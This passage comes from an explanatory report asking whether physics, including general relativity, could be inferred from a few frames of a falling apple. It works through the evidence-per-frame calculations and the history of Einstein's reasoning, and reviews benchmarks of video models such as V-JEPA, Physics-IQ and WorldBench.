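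The first was GPT-5.5, an image-and-text model that OpenAI has since replaced. It received still images of four ramp scenes, with prompts of varying detail. When the prompt gave little detail, it sometimes predicted that the ball would miss its target. When the prompt specified the release and the collision, it usually identified the right physical effects but often failed to predict that a single jelly wall would topple forward. It also tended to predict only that the cup of water might spill, when in the simulation it did. When asked about a change such as replacing the water with honey, it usually got the direction of the effect right but not whether the cup would tip.

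These answers are less damaging than they look. The two jelly walls slid without toppling because the table had little friction. The image did not show this, and the detailed prompt, as the researchers describe it, did not mention it. An ideal reasoner would also have given several possible outcomes, preferably with probabilities. Thorpe and colleagues accept a justified range of outcomes as a proper answer.

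LTX-2, a video generator, continued two of the scenes from a first frame and a written description. The objects collided incorrectly, and the water moved erratically. No values of density or friction could have produced those collisions, so the collision errors occurred because the generator had learned mechanics badly, not because the first frame didn't reveal these properties.

The researchers used V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts a compact internal description of a scene after a robot acts, to plan how to push the wall, then ran its plans in the simulator. For a push high on the wall, the plan produced roughly the right motion but did not reliably match the reference. When the wall behaved like concrete, the plan did not reliably adapt to the new material. The concrete test comes closest to the problem of hidden properties, but no planner could infer that a familiar-looking wall was concrete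 without being told or trying a push. The appendices describe the results for all three models without giving scores, so they are weak evidence of how often the models fail.

Different physical systems can produce the same observations but respond differently to an action, which is why Thorpe and colleagues call the problem "structural rather than architectural". More passive data may therefore make predictions look better without making them right. They concede that rich interventions or strong physical priors, among other things, may make it possible to recover the true system.

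With that concession, much of the claim no longer applies to video. It still holds for a single picture of a grey ball that could be steel or painted wood. But a longer video might show the ball denting a cushion, and a large archive contains both other people's interventions and enough examples of physical behavior to support strong priors. More passive footage can therefore help if it includes events that distinguish the possibilities.

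The researchers' demonstration with the robot supports this. The robot pours an unknown liquid with a fixed motion, and a program tries simulated liquids until one fills the second glass in the same way. The program uses the resulting viscosity estimate to plan the next pour. It could make the same estimate from a recording of somebody else's pour if it had data on how the glass moved. But if nobody in the recording tips the glass, a passive viewer cannot make them do it.

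## Could three frames of a falling apple suggest general relativity?

An apple falls without anyone intervening, and Yudkowsky's sentence is only about what a reasoner could think of after watching it fall. Whether the fall gives any reason to think of general relativity depends on how much that theory's predictions for the fall differ from those of Newton's theory.

In general relativity, unlike in Newton's theory, no force acts on a falling apple. Matter curves spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time, and a freely falling object follows the straightest path through it. Einstein's field equations relate the curvature to the matter and energy present. They imply that a clock near the ground runs slower than one a metre above it, by about one part in 10¹⁶, and that light bends as it passes a star. When gravity is weak and everything moves much more slowly than light,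 the theory's predictions nearly match Newton's.

### What the fall shows

Suppose the apple starts from rest and falls one metre. This takes 0.45 seconds, or about 14 frames at 30 frames per second, and the apple's final speed v is 4.43 metres per second. Relativity changes Newton's prediction by a fraction of roughly v²/c², where c is the speed of light:

v²/c² = 4.43² / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶

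After the apple falls the full metre, the two theories' predictions for its position therefore differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, roughly an eighth of the width of a proton. Other relativistic effects in the room are just as small. A ray of light crossing three metres, for example, falls by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres.

A webcam might locate the apple to within a millimetre. If two theories predict positions that differ by d, and the measurement error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each frame gives the true theory this much evidence on average:

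evidence per frame = d² / (2σ²) nats

For the apple, the formula gives 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ nats per frame, or 3.4 × 10⁻²⁶ bits (one nat is 1.44 bits). Collecting one bit would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years of video, two million times the age of the universe. A camera that could locate the apple to within the width of an atom would still need about 300 years. In any one frame, random error shifts the odds by about two parts in ten trillion, far more than the average evidence does, but it shifts them towards the wrong theory almost as often as towards the right one.

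The same formula works for other small effects on the fall:

| Effect | Shift after one metre | Evidence per frame | Frames for one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ m | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ bits | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Pull of a second apple half a metre away | 3 × 10⁻¹² m | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Weakening of gravity with height | 5 × 10⁻⁸ m | 2 × 10⁻⁹ bits | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Air drag | 2 × 10⁻³ m | 3 bits | 1 |

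These figures are generous, because they assume that every frame shows the apple at the end of its fall and that the errors are independent.

Detecting how gravity weakens with height could let the reasoner distinguish an attraction that falls off with distance from a constant one. An apple that falls a distance h towards a planet of radius R travels about h²/(3R) further than it would if gravity kept its starting strength. For a one-metre fall on Earth, that is 5 × 10⁻⁸ metres. Drag is a bigger obstacle than the number of frames, since five hundred million frames is only about six months of video. The effect of the weakening grows with the fourth power of the time since release, and to a close approximation so does the effect of drag. An error of one part in 40,000 in the reasoner's estimate of drag is therefore enough to cancel or imitate the weakening completely. The relativistic correction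 also grows with the fourth power of time, and an error of one part in ten trillion is enough to imitate it.

With only three frames, the problem is worse. If the apple's starting height, speed and acceleration are all unknown, Newton's theory, general relativity and a rule that apples speed up steadily can each fit any three positions exactly.

Three frames can show that the apple is accelerating. At 30 frames per second, it moves 10.9 millimetres further in the second interval than in the first. If each position has an error of a millimetre, this difference has an error of 2.4 millimetres. The measurement then provides about 14 bits of evidence for acceleration over steady motion and, with a calibration, gives the strength of gravity to within about 22%. The three frames provide at most 10⁻²⁵ bits of evidence for distinguishing general relativity from Newtonian gravity.

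### The objections from titotal

In the 2023 essay, titotal starts from the gravitational pull between two apples. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. The essay gets the force about right but gives the same number for the acceleration, which should be ten times larger, at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, because acceleration is force divided by mass. Each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, rather than the essay's 0.1, and in empty space they would meet after about 30 hours, rather than the essay's five days.

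The correction doesn't make the gravitational pull between two apples detectable on a webcam, since a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. Averaging many videos may not help either because, as titotal points out, air flowing around the apples might also draw them together slightly.

titotal also argues that the lack of visible attraction counts against Newton's theory. It does, but only a little. Newton's theory leaves the strength of gravity open, and a reasoner that has never seen a planet must consider many possible strengths. If it thought a visible pull and an invisible one equally likely, seeing none would cost the theory one bit.

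A more serious problem is that simpler explanations fit the frames equally well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might naturally accelerate. Newton's explanation requires a hidden object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view, which titotal thinks Ockham's razor counts heavily against. But a prior based on description length penalises the number of bits needed to specify the mass, not the mass itself, and a round number like 10²⁵ might take only ten bits to write. The hidden planet therefore incurs a smaller penalty than titotal suggests. Still, it barely improves the predictions. Accounting for the weakening of gravity gains 2 × 10⁻⁹ bits per frame, so it would take more than five years of footage to offset those ten bits, even without any drag.

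An accelerating spaceship is another of these explanations. According to *what is equivalence principle* (2020), acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable only in a small region, and measurements over large enough distances can distinguish them. Two apples half a metre apart on Earth fall towards the planet's centre, so their paths converge by about 80 nanometres over a one-metre fall, whereas in the spaceship they stay parallel. This convergence is about 14,000 times the effect of the apples' pull on each other, but more than 10,000 times smaller than the webcam's error.

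Yudkowsky's blade of grass has similar problems. Interpreting its bend would require knowing the grass's density and what holds it upright, and titotal points out that the reasoner knows neither. For a blade ten centimetres tall, the relativistic correction is about one part in 10¹⁷.

On a more charitable reading, which Yudkowsky doesn't spell out, the grass example illustrates weightlessness in free fall, the effect that led Einstein toward general relativity. Grass rooted in the ground sags under its own weight, but a blade falling beside the apple would straighten. Newton's theory also predicts this effect, so seeing it could prompt the idea of general relativity without being evidence for the theory.

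At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that the example pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so titotal concludes that nobody could derive general relativity from them. This goes slightly too far, because an artist's picture can carry information about real things the artist has seen, such as apples and light. But curved spacetime seems unlikely to have left any trace in the picture this way, since the artist couldn't see it.

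### How short is the theory?

Defenders of Yudkowsky's sentence can accept all of these numbers. He claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration. If the frames can't distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's, they don't favour Newton's either, so the ranking of the two depends entirely on the prior.

One defender estimates that a program simulating general relativity, with no limit on its running time, would take a few thousand bits. This seems plausible. In suitable units, and with the right mathematical vocabulary, the field equations fit on one line:

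G = 8πT

Here G describes the curvature of spacetime and T describes the matter and energy in it. In coordinates, the line becomes ten interdependent equations. Solomonoff induction compares programs that print pixels, so a program based on general relativity must solve these equations as well as state them. Its solver can be slow and crude, but a solver for Newton's theory can be shorter, and a rule of constant acceleration hardly needs one. The bridge rules are the same in all three programs, so they don't affect the comparison.

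Suppose general relativity takes 3,000 bits to specify, Newton's theory 500 and constant acceleration 50 (these numbers are invented). Newton's theory then starts with a 2,500-bit advantage over general relativity. Filming falling apples with a webcam since the Big Bang would have reduced that advantage by less than a millionth of a bit.

Yudkowsky supposes that the reasoner has already explored pure mathematics, which would make the gap much smaller. If it could state general relativity by combining five ideas from a library of 1,024, the theory would take only 50 bits. There would still be about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so the reasoner would need some other reason to pick this one.

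Symmetry could provide such a reason. Suppose a physicist requires that the laws take the same form in every coordinate system, that energy is conserved and that gravity is the curvature of a four-dimensional spacetime. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that if the equations also involve nothing beyond second derivatives, they must be Einstein's, apart from one optional constant. A reasoner that started with these requirements would soon arrive at general relativity.

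A reasoner relying on symmetry could have arrived at at least two relativistic theories of gravity, general relativity and one that the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed in the early 1910s. Nordström's theory was compatible with special relativity, described gravity by a single number at each point, and predicted that starlight would not bend. According to *The Genesis of General Relativity* (2017), Einstein preferred it in September 1913 to the other rivals of his own theory, and his only criticism was philosophical. The reasoner could shortlist both theories, but a falling apple could not help it choose between them.

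### From colour to relativity

Some defenders argue that the light in the picture would be more useful than the fall. An undergraduate commenting under *That Alien Message* gives the most detailed version. In it, the reasoner works out the laws of heat and finds that, by ordinary mechanics, a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. This suggests that the mechanics is wrong and energy comes in discrete amounts. The blue of the sky and the shape of water drops give more clues. Electrical attraction combined with the right symmetries leads to the laws of electromagnetism, then quantum theory, and finally a quantum particle that carries gravity. Because gravity attracts, the particle should have an even spin, such as 0 or 2, and spin 2 leads to general relativity.

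This is an impressive summary of how the parts of physics fit together, and a patient reasoner might manage a few of the steps. But the person who wrote it already knew where each step was supposed to lead. Even then, the last step does not lead only to general relativity, since spin 0 gives a theory more like Nordström's.

The webcam also doesn't record how much light there is at each wavelength, which the reasoner needs to know to recognise the light of a hot object. If we divide the visible range into 30 bands, each 10 nanometres wide, a spectrum consists of 30 numbers, but a pixel records only three. The spectrum can therefore change in 27 independent ways without changing the pixel, as long as no band's intensity becomes negative. For example, a pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green can produce the same pixel values.

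A reasoner that assumed the light came from a hot object could estimate the object's temperature from the three numbers. But the colour of the apple's skin also affects them, and the reasoner would first have to guess the formula for the spectrum. titotal adds that the formula depends on temperature, a concept the reasoner doesn't yet have.

Lenses bend different colours by different amounts, so the edges of objects in a photograph can have coloured fringes. Several commenters suggested using this effect as a crude prism. If the lens spreads the visible range over two pixels near the edge of the picture, each pixel covers about 150 nanometres of wavelength, while the dark lines that hydrogen leaves in sunlight are mostly less than one nanometre wide. A reasoner could learn from the fringes that the three colour channels measure related things that the lens bends by different amounts, but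 it would be very unlikely to find the lines that helped physicists discover quantum theory.

Special relativity takes fewer steps to reach than general relativity. If the laws of motion are the same for all observers moving at constant speed, and no place or direction is special, then the maximum speed is the only number left to determine. An infinite maximum gives the older physics of Galileo and Newton, and a finite one gives special relativity. A mathematically minded reasoner might well think of both, and in that sense special relativity is easy to guess.

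The webcam video can't show whether there is a maximum speed. Light crosses a three-metre room in ten nanoseconds, and the time between frames is about three million times longer. The reasoner learns from the apple only that any maximum speed is well above four metres per second.

A different argument starts from the fact that apples exist. Pure Newtonian mechanics can't explain stable atoms or chemistry, so a reasoner that worked out which laws permit apples might favour quantum theory and special relativity. This argument is good if the reasoner has unlimited computing power and believes the picture shows a real object. It supports general relativity much less, because an apple's structure hardly depends on gravity. The step from special to general relativity would still depend on a preference for theories that fit together well.

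### Adding the night sky

Another reply is that a few minutes of video would be enough if it included the night sky, since gravity bends starlight. The Sun bends light that grazes its edge by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A webcam that spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels covers about 112 arcseconds per pixel, so this bending would shift a star's image by about 1/64 of a pixel.

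That shift could be measured in principle, since the visual microphone measured movements of a few thousandths of a pixel, but the star is next to the Sun. In 1913 Einstein asked the astronomer George Ellery Hale whether anyone could measure the bending without an eclipse, and Hale replied that the sky there was too bright. The reasoner would need footage showing the stars during a total eclipse and the same stars at another time of year. The bending is far weaker for stars seen at night. For a star 90 degrees from the Sun, it is about 0.004 arcseconds, or less than 1/25,000 of a pixel.

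Video of the planets could reveal much more about gravity than video of any number of falling apples. A webcam pixel covers an angle about as small as the error in Tycho Brahe's naked-eye measurements, which was one or two sixtieths of a degree. Johannes Kepler worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits from those measurements, so years of footage that showed the planets clearly could lead a capable reasoner to Newton's inverse-square law.

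To get from there to Einstein, the reasoner could use the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. titotal gives the difference as 38 arcseconds a century, close to the first estimate, made in 1859. The accepted figure is 43. Even after a hundred years, the difference would be less than half a webcam pixel. The reasoner would also have to subtract the much larger effects of the other planets and film Mercury in twilight. Averaging many observations might make the anomaly identifiable from a century of good footage. The reasoner would then have to rule out an unseen planet, like the hypothesized Vulcan, as the cause.

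### What Einstein already had

Yudkowsky cites Einstein as a precedent. According to *Einstein's Speed*, Einstein used Mercury's orbit only to check general relativity. Yudkowsky also imagines another Earth where physicists found the theory only after decades of measurements. People there are sure that even a perfect Bayesian could not have found it from Mercury alone.

Einstein started with much more than three frames, as the historian John Norton describes in *Einstein for Everyone*. By 1907 Einstein had special relativity, which he had developed to fit the existing laws of electricity and magnetism, and Newton's theory of gravity, which centuries of astronomy had confirmed almost perfectly. The two conflicted because Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity has no universal "now". Other physicists saw several easy ways to resolve the conflict.

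Einstein rejected these repairs because they implied that a body moving sideways would fall slightly less far than one dropped from rest. Nobody could measure this difference, which for an apple thrown at a few metres per second would be of the same order as the 10⁻¹⁶ calculated above. Einstein thought that all bodies should fall in exactly the same way, and looked for a theory that required this.

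Einstein had good evidence for this principle, though it couldn't settle a difference that small. A body's inertial mass measures how strongly it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. If the two are always equal, everything falls at the same rate. According to Tom Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Newton confirmed the equality to one part in a thousand, Laplace to one part in ten million, and Loránd Eötvös to one part in a billion. In *What Was Einstein's Principle of Equivalence?*, Norton describes this unexplained coincidence as the key to Einstein's breakthrough in 1907.

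One falling apple can't show that different objects fall at the same rate, because there is nothing to compare it with. Comparing two different objects over a one-metre fall could confirm this to about one part in a thousand, roughly the precision Newton achieved, but only in a vacuum. In the three-frame clip, the comparison would be accurate to about 30%.

From there, Einstein took eight years to reach the final equations. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity slows clocks and bends light. He then turned to the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for help with curved geometry. According to Janssen and Renn's *Untying the Knot*, Einstein's notebook from this period shows that he considered the right field equations about three years before he published them. But in 1913 he and Grossmann published incorrect ones. Norton explains that they expected space around the Sun to be flat, and so wrongly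 concluded that equations close to the final ones could not reproduce Newton's results.

Einstein's 1913 theory predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. An expedition set out to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia interned its leader. A successful measurement would have contradicted the theory.

Yudkowsky had written that Einstein made no mistake in his reasoning that required more experimental evidence to correct. Under *Einstein's Speed*, a commenter pointed out that the 1913 theory had also failed on Mercury, predicting only about half the observed effect, and that this was one of the main reasons Einstein abandoned it. The reply was "Correction accepted." Norton lists two other reasons, both theoretical. The theory did not extend the relativity of motion to rotation, and Einstein's argument that its equations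 were the only possible ones had failed. Observation therefore helped Einstein correct his mistake, but much of the correction came from reasoning.

This history supports part of Yudkowsky's case. Einstein narrowed an enormous range of possible theories to a few, mostly by thinking about laws he already knew. Zahavy makes a similar point for a different purpose, arguing that a machine that only compresses data would have had no reason to look beyond Newton's theory, since it fitted nearly everything. That may be true of a system that improves its theory only when its predictions fail, but it is less convincing for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which still assigns probability to rival theories when the leading one predicts well. Zahavy also thinks that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions.

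The comparison with a webcam is much weaker. Einstein's assumptions came from experiments with magnets, pendulums, light and planets. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Einstein's Speed* that people remember those whose armchair reasoning succeeded and tend to forget the others. Nordström reasoned from much the same physics and arrived at a different theory.

### Considered, supported or probable?

A list of every computable hypothesis would include general relativity even without the apple, but getting the theory onto a shortlist is harder. A reasoner that starts with only a preference for short programs would rank a theory thousands of bits long far below simpler rules that fit the same three positions. A reasoner that knew the physics of 1907 could have general relativity among a handful of candidates. One that knew only pure mathematics is the difficult case. It might reach the theory by assuming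 that physical laws tend to be geometric and symmetric, but that assumption would come from its prior, and the frames would show it little more than that things accelerate.

The three frames favour general relativity by about 14 bits over a theory in which apples drift at constant speed. They don't meaningfully favour it over Newton's theory or a rule of constant acceleration.

General relativity could be probable after three frames only if it was nearly as probable as Newton's theory and all the simpler rules beforehand. A reasoner that had learned physics from recorded lectures could meet that condition. It might be 99% confident in general relativity while watching the apple, but it would have been just as confident without the video.

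## What have machines that learn from video worked out about physics?

Engineers have trained neural networks on far more video than three frames, in some cases years of it. The training program hides part of a clip, the network predicts the hidden part, and the program adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the video because the program can check the prediction against the part it hid.

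Training machines on video is the closest thing to a real test of passive learning, but it isn't a pure test, because much of the footage shows people handling objects and many video generators also learn from written captions.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, by Motamed, Culp and colleagues, is the published version of a paper discussed earlier. It describes both sides of the debate over whether a network can learn physics without interacting with the world. Optimists say that prediction forces a network to learn physics, because it is hard to guess the next frame without knowing that things fall. They point out that language models learned a great deal from the equally simple task of predicting the next word. Sceptics object that a passive network can't intervene, and that it can produce realistic video by copying common patterns.

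All these networks fall far short of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Training produces one set of parameters instead of weighing every hypothesis, and the networks usually process only a few seconds of video at a time. Their successes are therefore more informative than their failures. Anything a network learns from video alone must have been in the video, whereas a failure may be due to the network, the training method or the choice of clips.

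### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test infants' grasp of physics by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of them impossible, and measuring how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a similar test to V-JEPA, a network developed at Meta.

V-JEPA's encoder turns video into a compact list of numbers, and the model learns by predicting those numbers instead of pixels. During training, one copy of the encoder receives a clip with blocks hidden, and a second copy receives the whole clip. Another network, the predictor, then predicts the second copy's numbers from the first's. This would be trivial if the encoder produced the same numbers for every clip, much as the pendulum program described earlier could satisfy its equation by outputting zero. To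 discourage this, the second copy's parameters are a slow running average of the first's.

In the test, V-JEPA predicts the numbers the encoder will produce for the next few frames. The researchers measure the distance between the predicted and actual numbers, which they call "surprise". If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, surprise should rise. V-JEPA gets a pair of videos right if the impossible one causes more surprise, so guessing would score 50%.

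V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys tests, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A network that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video, all from 2024 or earlier, scored close to chance.

The results varied a lot between physical properties. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 86% on vanishing objects in IntPhys and 98% on unsupported objects in GRASP. On solidity and collisions, it did not do significantly better than an untrained network. It detected violations of gravity in GRASP (75%, against 55% for the untrained network) but not in InfLevel. The untrained network's 58% on unsupported objects suggests that some of the answers can be guessed from superficial features. The researchers chose the length of preceding video that gave the best score for each property, so these are best-case figures.

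After training on only 128 hours of instructional videos, V-JEPA scored over 70% on every property the researchers considered in that comparison. An infant awake for ten hours a day has about 1,800 hours of experience by six months, the age at which many infants are surprised when a board seems to pass through a hidden glass. But V-JEPA's training repeated the 128 hours about 2,000 times, and infants also touch and drop things. The researchers compared V-JEPA's IntPhys scores with those of people recruited online, not infants, and V-JEPA did at least as well on every property.

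These results count against the view that a learner needs built-in knowledge of objects to discover that they persist. They don't show that V-JEPA has learned any law in the sense used in this report, because a network can predict that an unsupported box will fall without representing how fast it will accelerate.

Meta's next version, V-JEPA 2, learned from 22 million videos. According to Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment*, it scored only slightly above chance on a harder set of tests, IntPhys 2, partly because its memory holds only a few seconds of video. Neuroscientist Karl Friston told the magazine that V-JEPA lacks a proper way to represent uncertainty. It makes a single prediction even when a ball could bounce either way.

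V-JEPA is also designed to discard details such as the movement of leaves. This probably helps it learn about objects, but it could also permanently remove the faint traces of sound or pulse described earlier.

### Beyond the training examples

Real footage makes it hard to know whether a network has learned a law or remembered a similar clip. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training video generators from scratch on simulated videos of balls. The balls moved at constant speed, collided without losing energy, or fell along a parabola. Each generator received the first three frames of a 32-frame clip and had to produce the rest.

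For balls moving at constant speed, the largest generator in this comparison, trained on three million clips, had an average velocity error of 0.012 when speeds and sizes were within its training range. The same measurement on the simulator's own videos gave an error of 0.010, so the generator had almost no room to improve. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Larger networks and more data did not fix this.

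New combinations of familiar objects were easier. The researchers built each scene from four of eight objects, which gives 70 possible combinations, and kept ten combinations for testing. As the training set grew from 600,000 clips to six million, the share of generated videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%.

The failures suggest that the generators copied their training clips instead of learning the law. A generator trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball turn round, apparently copying a fast ball that moved the other way. In another test, a generator trained only on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. By comparing features in pairs, Kang and colleagues found that the generators relied most on colour, then size, then velocity, and least on shape.

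An ideal reasoner would probably have done better with the same clips. The training videos contain no slow balls, so the rule that balls keep their velocity and the rule that slow balls turn round fit them equally well. A preference for short programs favours the first rule. The generators' training instead biased them towards resemblance to stored examples, so their failure is weak evidence about how much can be inferred from the clips.

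*Apple-π* (2026) found a related weakness in newer video models, which did worse on scenes where several laws apply in turn than on scenes with one law. For example, if a ball rolls off a table and hits another ball, its speed at the end of the fall determines the collision. The models often failed to carry such quantities over from one stage to the next.

### Predicting filmed experiments

Tests with simulated balls may also disadvantage networks trained on ordinary video. For their Physics-IQ benchmark, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 real experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. They recorded each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A video generator receives up to the first three seconds, or only the final frame of that footage, and must generate the next five seconds.

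The score depends on where, when and how much movement occurs, and on how closely the pixels match. Two recordings of the same experiment never agree perfectly, so the researchers set the agreement between real recordings at 100. The best of eight systems, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. OpenAI's original Sora scored 10.

Sora's videos nevertheless looked the most realistic. When a language model had to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, compared with 77.3% for the best version of VideoPoet. Across all eight systems, the correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46, which is not statistically significant with so few systems. Without Sora, the published scores of the other seven give a weak positive correlation of about 0.2. Sora lost points partly because it often cut to another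 shot, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a mistake about physics.

Human judges agreed that the generated videos' physics was poor. In 200 comparisons with real videos, they found the generated one more plausible only three times. But the generators got some experiments right, such as paint smearing across glass, and Motamed and colleagues concluded that it may be possible to learn some physical principles from observation alone.

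The benchmark had faults. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the original researchers, found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear descriptions and 59 contained irrelevant movements. Some descriptions made a correct prediction impossible because they were factually wrong or confused what had already happened with what was about to happen. The team corrected these faults, changed the scoring and tested six newer generators, including Sora 2. The ranking changed substantially, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between the old and new versions, which corresponds to about four of the 15 pairs of generators changing order. Small differences on the original benchmark therefore mean little, but bad descriptions alone seem unlikely to explain the gap between 29.5 and 100.

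### The gravity in a generated video

A more direct test is to measure the acceleration of objects in generated videos. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed falling objects in front of a checkerboard of known size and gave the opening of each video to a generator. They tracked the object in the generated continuation and fitted a curve to its fall. On the real videos, this method gave 9.78 m/s², close to the true 9.81.

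NVIDIA's Cosmos models, which can continue a video from several frames, gave these averages for objects dropped straight down:

| Model | Filmed drops (m/s²) | Simulated drops (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1, autoregressive | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| Cosmos-1, diffusion | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Cosmos-2, 2 billion parameters | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| Cosmos-2, 14 billion parameters | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Cosmos-2.5 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

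In the table, each model's value for gravity came much closer to 9.81 on one kind of scene than on the other, although Upadhyay and colleagues say that the models performed similarly on real and simulated scenes. The results also varied widely between generated videos, even for the same object on the same path, so a model with a good average can still have produced many inaccurate falls. The paths usually looked right, either straight lines or parabolas, but the objects fell at the wrong rate.

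Six other generators received only one image. On the simulated drops, the average acceleration was below 1.3 m/s² for five of them, including Runway Gen-4.5, and 5.8 m/s² for the sixth, Kling 3.0. These results are partly a calibration problem, because a single image doesn't specify the frame rate or the real size of the objects. A perfect fall shown at a third of its true speed would give a measured gravity of only 1.09 m/s². But slow motion can't explain everything. Thozhiyoor and colleagues used a test of falling times that cancels out the frame rate, and still concluded that video models "don't know Galileo's principle".

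WorldBench also tested liquids by dropping a steel ball into a tube and calculating the viscosity from the ball's final speed. Most comparisons between glycerine, corn syrup and honey were near chance, so the models barely distinguished thicker liquids from thinner ones. They did better with friction, and most models distinguished rubber from plastic.

In *PhysResponse*, the source of the earlier sliding-block example, Li and colleagues tested whether ten video generators follow a stated value of gravity, friction or speed. They gave each generator the first frame of a simulated scene and a description that included these values. To find the gravity implied by each generated video, they reran the simulation with many values of gravity, keeping everything else fixed, and chose the value that produced the motion closest to the video's. They recovered friction and speed the same way.

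The lowest typical errors among the generators were 73.5% for gravity, 68.7% for friction and 53.5% for initial speed. On correct videos, the same procedure gave errors of 3.6%, 1.4% and 1.1%. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error, but when prompted for the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², it produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s².

These errors don't show that the generators had learned nothing about gravity. A generator that had learned Earth's gravity perfectly but ignored the description would be wrong by 59% when asked for 24 m/s², the highest setting, and by about 500% when asked for the Moon's gravity. The results show more clearly that the generators hardly responded to the requested value. Within each scene, the rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten generators, compared with 0.77 for correct videos.

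Li and colleagues also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a sliding book tips a can onto a shelf only if the book moves fast enough. Tossing a coin for each scene would get both outcomes right 25% of the time. The best generator got both right 42% of the time, with descriptions that often gave the outcome away. With descriptions that didn't reveal the outcome, no generator exceeded 12%. A generator that produces the same outcome for both scenes always fails this test, which may be why so many scored below 25%.

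Common measures of video quality can miss such failures. A still video made by repeating the first frame scored better than all ten generators on two standard measures of picture similarity and on the average error in the objects' positions.

Li and colleagues trained one of the weaker generators further on simulated videos of 16 kinds of interaction. On four other kinds, its error in gravity fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version, and its error in speed fell from 93% to about 15%. These four kinds used familiar objects and the same ranges of values as the training videos, so the improvement isn't evidence that the generator can extrapolate. The descriptions also stated the physical values, which gave the generator a calibration that ordinary footage lacks. Still, the improvement suggests that much of the original failure came from the generator's earlier training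 data.

### What the networks represent

The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a model that captures how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. A network trained only on passive video has no input for its own actions, so it could meet at most the first half of this definition, and whether it does depends partly on its internal workings.

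Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for physical quantities inside V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, a network that predicts pixels. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, the researchers trained a small program called a probe to estimate a quantity, such as a ball's speed, from that layer's activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that quantity.

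Probes could detect speed and the size of the acceleration in the earliest layers, but direction only about a third of the way through. At that same depth, accuracy in telling possible from impossible videos jumped from near 50% to between 85% and 95%. The information then became harder to read towards the output.

Joseph and colleagues found that the network represented motion less compactly than a video game's physics engine, which stores an object's velocity once and uses it for every calculation. The network spread information about direction over dozens of components, in a form that overlapped little with the one it used to judge whether an event was possible. When the researchers tried to make the network represent a different direction, changing one component left an error of more than 80 degrees, while changing all of them together reduced the error to less than half a degree.

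Both abilities depended on the same part of the network. When the researchers stopped that part from comparing nearby regions and moments, the network became much worse at both tasks but could still classify photographs almost as well as before.

This is good evidence against a tidy physics engine, but weaker evidence that the network has learned no laws, because a network can compute a law with numbers spread over many components. Direction is also of little use in judging most of the impossible videos, since a ball that vanishes is impossible whichever way it was rolling. The researchers measured motion with single balls moving in straight lines, so they didn't test whether the network represents forces or collisions.

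### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A model of planetary orbits is the clearest example of a machine that predicts accurately without having learned the expected law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a neural network on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. The network received coordinates instead of video, so it didn't have to find the planets in a picture. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

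The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's theory should need only a few examples, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 other solar systems and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's formula multiplies the two masses and divides by the square of the distance. The search returned a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples, and three of those formulas didn't include distance.

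Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb instead of one law. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. A network often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one, so it had kept enough information to predict the next move.

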